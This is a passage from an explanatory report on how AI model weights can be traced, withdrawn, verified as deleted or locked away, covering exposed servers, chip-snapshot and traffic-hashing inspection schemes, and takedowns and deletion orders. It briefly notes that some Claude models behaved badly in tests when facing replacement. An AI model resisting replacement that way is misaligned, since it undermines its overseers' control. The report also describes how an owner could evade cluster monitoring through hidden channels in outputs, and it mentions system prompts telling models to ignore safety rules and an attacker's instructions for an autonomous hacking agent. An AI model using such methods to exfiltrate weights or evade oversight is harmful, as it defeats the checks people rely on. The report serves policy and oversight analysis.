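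The scans also showed which models the servers were running. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and 72 per cent of the quantised formats recorded used 4 bits per weight. Models with 8 to 14 billion weights were the most common size. More than 48 per cent of hosts advertised tool use, such as running code or calling other software. At least 201 used a standard system prompt with instructions to ignore the model's safety rules. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers could see only the prompts that servers exposed.

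Finding a server doesn't identify its owner. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the network of 16 to 19 per cent of the hosts, depending on the method. The share of owners who can't be identified is probably higher, because even when researchers know that an address belongs to a home internet provider, they usually can't tell which customer is using it, and only the provider can pass on a warning.

Criminals run such scans too. In summer 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected model server. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026). Most came from people looking for usable models, trying stolen access keys or searching for exposed configuration files. One attacker sent the decoy complete instructions for an AI agent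 to find new targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. On a real server, the owner would have paid for the computation, and no provider could have stopped the attacker by closing an account.

Scans miss most of the places where a copy could be. Ollama accepts requests only from its own machine unless the user changes a setting, so a scan from outside can't detect an ordinary installation. The SentinelLABS scan also didn't cover other programs that run models. No scan of this kind can find a model behind a company's firewall, on a computer with no internet connection or in a file that nobody is running. The results therefore give a minimum number of exposed servers, but are little help in estimating the number of copies.

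### Checking what large clusters run

Governments may want to know what happens inside data centres that outsiders cannot scan, for example to enforce a treaty on dangerous models. Researchers have proposed checking the chips themselves or the data that enters and leaves the building.

#### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a way to check that nobody has used a large number of specialised AI chips for a forbidden training run:

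1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner stores this snapshot, and the chip records its hash.
2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the hashes and look for physical tampering.
4. For each hash, the owner has to produce a training record that would have led to that snapshot. The inspectors test the record without repeating the whole run, and check whether the run broke any rules.

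Random inspections work because a large run uses many chips. Suppose each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. The chance that it saves at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent. If a forbidden run uses 1 per cent of the owner's chips for the whole month, a randomly chosen chip has a 0.95 per cent chance of holding evidence of it. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, the inspectors would have to check

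ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0095) ≈ 241 chips.

If the run used only 0.1 per cent of the chips, inspectors would have to check about 2,400 chips. Shavit estimates that inspectors could catch runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world with roughly 232,000 inspections a year, assuming the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

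The plan depends on several things that don't exist yet. Chipmakers would have to build in the snapshot software and refuse to approve versions without it. Governments would have to track every advanced chip from the factory, since inspectors can't choose a chip they don't know about. Researchers would need a reliable way to detect a false training record, which Shavit presents as an open problem. Some chips would have to be exempt because the same hardware also runs other work, such as climate models, and there is no simple way to tell that work apart from training.

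Older chips without the necessary security features, ordinary graphics cards and small training runs would also escape. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 32B on 10 million tokens, as in the earlier example, takes about one five-millionth of the computation of a run of 10²⁵ operations.

For anyone trying to withdraw a model, the biggest gap in Shavit's plan is that it covers training. Once a model exists, he says, people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. He suggests that inspectors could also use snapshots to check which models a monitored chip runs. But a snapshot's hash would match only if the chip held the same slice of the model at the same precision. To identify a quantised copy, inspectors would need the snapshot itself so they could compare its weights with the original's.

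#### Hashing a cluster's traffic

The other proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), requires no changes to the chips. Every cable between a cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway that hashes everything going in or out and sends only the hashes to inspectors. The owner has to store the data. Inspectors can later pick any hash and have a secure facility check the matching data, for example by repeating the calculation that supposedly produced it.

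The owner could try to hide messages in details that the hashes don't cover, such as the labels on data packets or the gaps between packets. The gateway therefore overwrites the free parts of the labels with random numbers and sends packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to the random numbers, so neither can choose them. Each side can also watch the other's equipment through passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, so neither has to trust a processor that the other built.

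The model's answers remain a way out, because an owner could hide data in the small rounding differences that any check has to tolerate. Using the results of Rinberg and colleagues, Cankaya and colleagues put this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 processors that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that makes

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that speed, the owner could send out a 1 TB model in 2.3 days. This worst case assumes that every processor is busy and the owner manipulates every answer. Software that always gives exactly the same output on the same hardware would prevent most of this leakage. An owner who faked hardware failures to send signals could transmit only about 1,000 bits a day.

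The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the cluster, but it doesn't directly prevent the work. It also doesn't limit hidden data on the way in, so someone could disguise a banned model as customers' uploads and bring it into the cluster. Guards would have to make sure that the building has no other connection, such as a concealed radio. The researchers haven't built the device, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

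Cankaya and colleagues' plan does not cover undeclared computers, and Shavit's works only if governments can account for the chips. This limitation matters more for running models than for training them, since the twenty processors needed to hold Kimi K3 would fit in one small room. These systems might therefore catch a government that secretly trains a new leading model, but would probably miss a group that runs a stolen one.

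### Switching off a hosted model

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and didn't have to look for copies because the company controlled access to both. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, a problem the company considered narrow.

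Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

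The withdrawal quickly cut off all customer access, but it didn't destroy the weights, so Anthropic could restore the models within a day. It also didn't affect answers that customers had already saved, or what other models had learned from those answers.

Even so, a hosted model can be hard to trace through its customers' software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for internal tools, automated agents and outside suppliers that might still send requests to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It noted that the two were the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a company that searched for only one name could miss the other.

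#### Whether access is an export

The directive's legal basis is disputed. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. An order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the directive as extending technology-transfer laws to cover merely using a model.

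Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users from a limited group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter didn't explain how that rule could justify excluding a Canadian or Japanese customer, or which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a law that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

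The main legal question is whether a user who gets an answer to a prompt has received an export. Under US rules, "releasing" controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the US counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The essay argues that an answer from Fable 5 releases nothing, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or code. In 2016 the department wrote that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

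Commerce could reply that users can distil a model from its answers, so access amounts to a transfer. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from the finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving that program to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the existing rules, but it doesn't settle whether they make sense for AI, because a foreign company could learn far more about building a rival model from millions of answers than most people could learn from a finished program.

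Another theory is that individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to make something that already requires a licence. That could apply to an answer with detailed weapons designs, but the letter restricted two whole models. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models are protected "informational materials". Commerce withdrew the directive a week later.

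#### The rules on exporting weights

Sending someone the weights is much closer to an export, since the recipient gets the technology itself. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a specific control for weights, requiring a licence to export those of the most advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Requiring a licence for open weights would be pointless because anyone can already download them.

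The control never had much effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Harvard Law Review describes this as a rescission, but the rule remained in the regulations. In May 2026 GAO, Congress's watchdog, decided that the announcement was a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. So when Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic a month later, the regulations still had a category for model weights, which the government had said it would not enforce.

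The classification for model weights, 4E091, was removed on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and says the rule was never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this change removed 4E091.

The new rule focuses on hardware. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide companies based in China and certain other countries with computing power above a threshold, set at the combined power of about 760 H100 processors. A Chinese company could still download an American open-weight model and run it on chips it already owns.

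US law therefore no longer has a special category for exporting weights, but developers still can't send them wherever they like. General restrictions on military and weapons-related uses still apply, and the Commerce Department could send another letter. A future licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any such system.

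### Removing an open-weight model

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and put the weights of two of them on Hugging Face. The larger one had 141 billion weights. By the next day the team had taken the files down. It apologised and said it had forgotten to test the models for toxic output, which Microsoft required before a release.

People had already downloaded the weights. They uploaded copies under other account names and made quantised versions, and hosting companies were soon selling access to the larger model. Microsoft had released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants permission irrevocably, so the company had little legal basis for demanding that others delete their copies.

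| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | WizardLM-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the weights | Anthropic | Anyone who had downloaded them |
| What the withdrawal did | Stopped customers from using the models | Removed the official download |
| What was left | Weights that Anthropic could switch back on | Copies that Microsoft couldn't reach |

A takedown can still slow the spread of a model. New users have to find another source and decide whether to trust it, and programs that load the model by its official name stop working. This happened in August 2024, when the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face. Volunteers soon uploaded a replacement copy, and developers changed their programs to use it. The removal may have hurt careful users more than malicious ones, because the official page was the easiest place to get a trustworthy file.

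A hub could also block every file whose hash matches that of a withdrawn file. This would catch exact copies under new names, but the hub could find altered copies only by comparing weights, which would take much more computation. Neither method affects copies outside the hub.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered several companies to delete models as well as the data used to train them. The aim is to stop a company from profiting from data it should never have had.

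| Company | Year | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Facebook users' data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Some users' photos, and face-recognition models trained on users' photos |
| WW International | 2022 | Data collected from children without parental consent, and algorithms derived from it |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Customers' images from a face-recognition system, and models derived from them |

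The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts. Its order gave the company 90 days to destroy the affected models and required a statement under penalty of perjury that it had done so. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used outside suppliers, so it also had to tell other companies to delete what they held.

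These orders relied on the company knowing where its models were. They show that a US agency can make a company give up a model, but not that it could recall one from the public. If Everalbum had published its weights, the order would have bound Everalbum but not the people who had downloaded them. The Cambridge Analytica order shows another weakness, since the company had already gone bankrupt when the FTC issued it.

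#### Whether weights contain copies of protected works

Copyright owners could demand more if the weights themselves count as copies of their works, because courts in many countries can order the destruction of infringing copies, whoever holds them. Within a week in November 2025, a British and a German court reached different conclusions about whether weights count as copies.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its pictures. The High Court in London accepted that an infringing copy could be something intangible, such as a file. But it found that the model doesn't store or reproduce the pictures it learned from, so it rejected this part of the claim. In December, Getty received permission to appeal.

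In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights society showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The Regional Court in Munich concluded that the weights therefore contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though no one could identify which weights stored them. The judgment was open to appeal.

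The laws differ, and so did the evidence. Stable Diffusion's roughly one billion weights take up about 2 GB at 16 bits each, and it was trained on around two billion pictures. That is about one byte per picture, so the model can't contain all of them, but it can contain some. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried to get the model to reproduce the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in its training data, and succeeded with about a hundred. Whether weights contain a work is therefore better decided for each work than for a whole model.

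If other courts follow Munich, a copyright owner might seek the destruction of an entire model because of a few songs. The developer would probably offer to block the lyrics with a filter instead, but that would leave the weights unchanged. The developer could also try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful. The models retained about 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but after the researchers quantised them to 4 bits, the figure rose to 83 per cent. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that they often rounded to the same values as the original weights.

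### How someone could verify deletion

A sworn statement, like Everalbum's, gives a company a reason to be honest but doesn't let anyone check whether the statement is true. An auditor could look through storage systems, backups and access logs, although a dishonest company could show the auditor only some of its machines.

A stronger test works on one device at a time. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed it in 2010 for small embedded computers. To check that a 2 TB drive no longer holds Kimi K3, an auditor could fill it with 2 TB of random data and then request all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a drive that returns every byte has no room left for a 1.56 TB model. Sending the data takes about four and a half hours at 1 Gbit/s. The auditor has to know the drive's true capacity and make sure that no other machine is supplying any of the data. The test can't detect copies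 on other drives.

Encryption can make deletion faster. If a company has only ever stored a model in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. The company still has to show that nobody kept the key or saved an unencrypted copy while the model was in use.

These methods can prove that a particular copy is gone, but they cannot prove that it was the last one, because a hidden copy sends no signal. Verification is therefore most convincing when the owner has kept the weights on a few machines from the beginning and recorded every transfer.

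### Locking a model away

After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI withdrew one of the models involved, an internal prototype, from its own researchers. In a statement updated on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". It didn't say it had deleted the model.

OpenAI's later technical report gives a more complicated timeline. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with this family of models had stopped and that the weights were locked down. On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July, a day after the public statement, it found another checkpoint from the same family still handling a small amount of traffic and shut it down. OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations and began encrypting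 the files with new keys.

OpenAI owned the model, controlled the network and had help from outside security specialists, yet it needed six more days to find the last known checkpoint. A company with worse records, or one trying to recall a model from business partners, would probably take longer. The case also shows why a withdrawal order should specify whether it covers earlier checkpoints and derived models.

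Encrypting the prototype preserves it. Investigators may need to run it again to understand why it behaved as it did, and researchers could use it to test whether new safeguards would have stopped it. But the company, or anyone who obtains the files and the new keys, could also put it back into use.

#### Keeping retired models

Developers also withdraw models for ordinary reasons, usually because a newer one is better or cheaper to run. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It explained that some users value particular models and that researchers can learn from old ones. Some Claude models had also behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic thought that making retirement less final might reduce this. It added that models might have morally relevant preferences, though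 it considered this uncertain.

Whatever view one takes of what models are, there is a scientific reason to preserve them, because nobody can repeat an experiment exactly without the original model. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would close access to its Codex models within days, although about a hundred research papers had used them. After complaints, it kept them available to researchers. A preserved file can also serve as evidence. If a developer has deleted a model, the developer can't compare its weights with those of a suspected copy, and an investigator can't search it for a backdoor that only came to light later.

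Storage is cheap, but a stored model can be stolen, and its owner may watch it less closely over time. For most retired models this risk is small, because better models are soon available to everyone. The risk is larger for a model with dangerous abilities that no public model has. An owner could keep such a model encrypted on a machine with no network connection, divide the key among several people, and set a date to decide whether there is still a reason to keep it.
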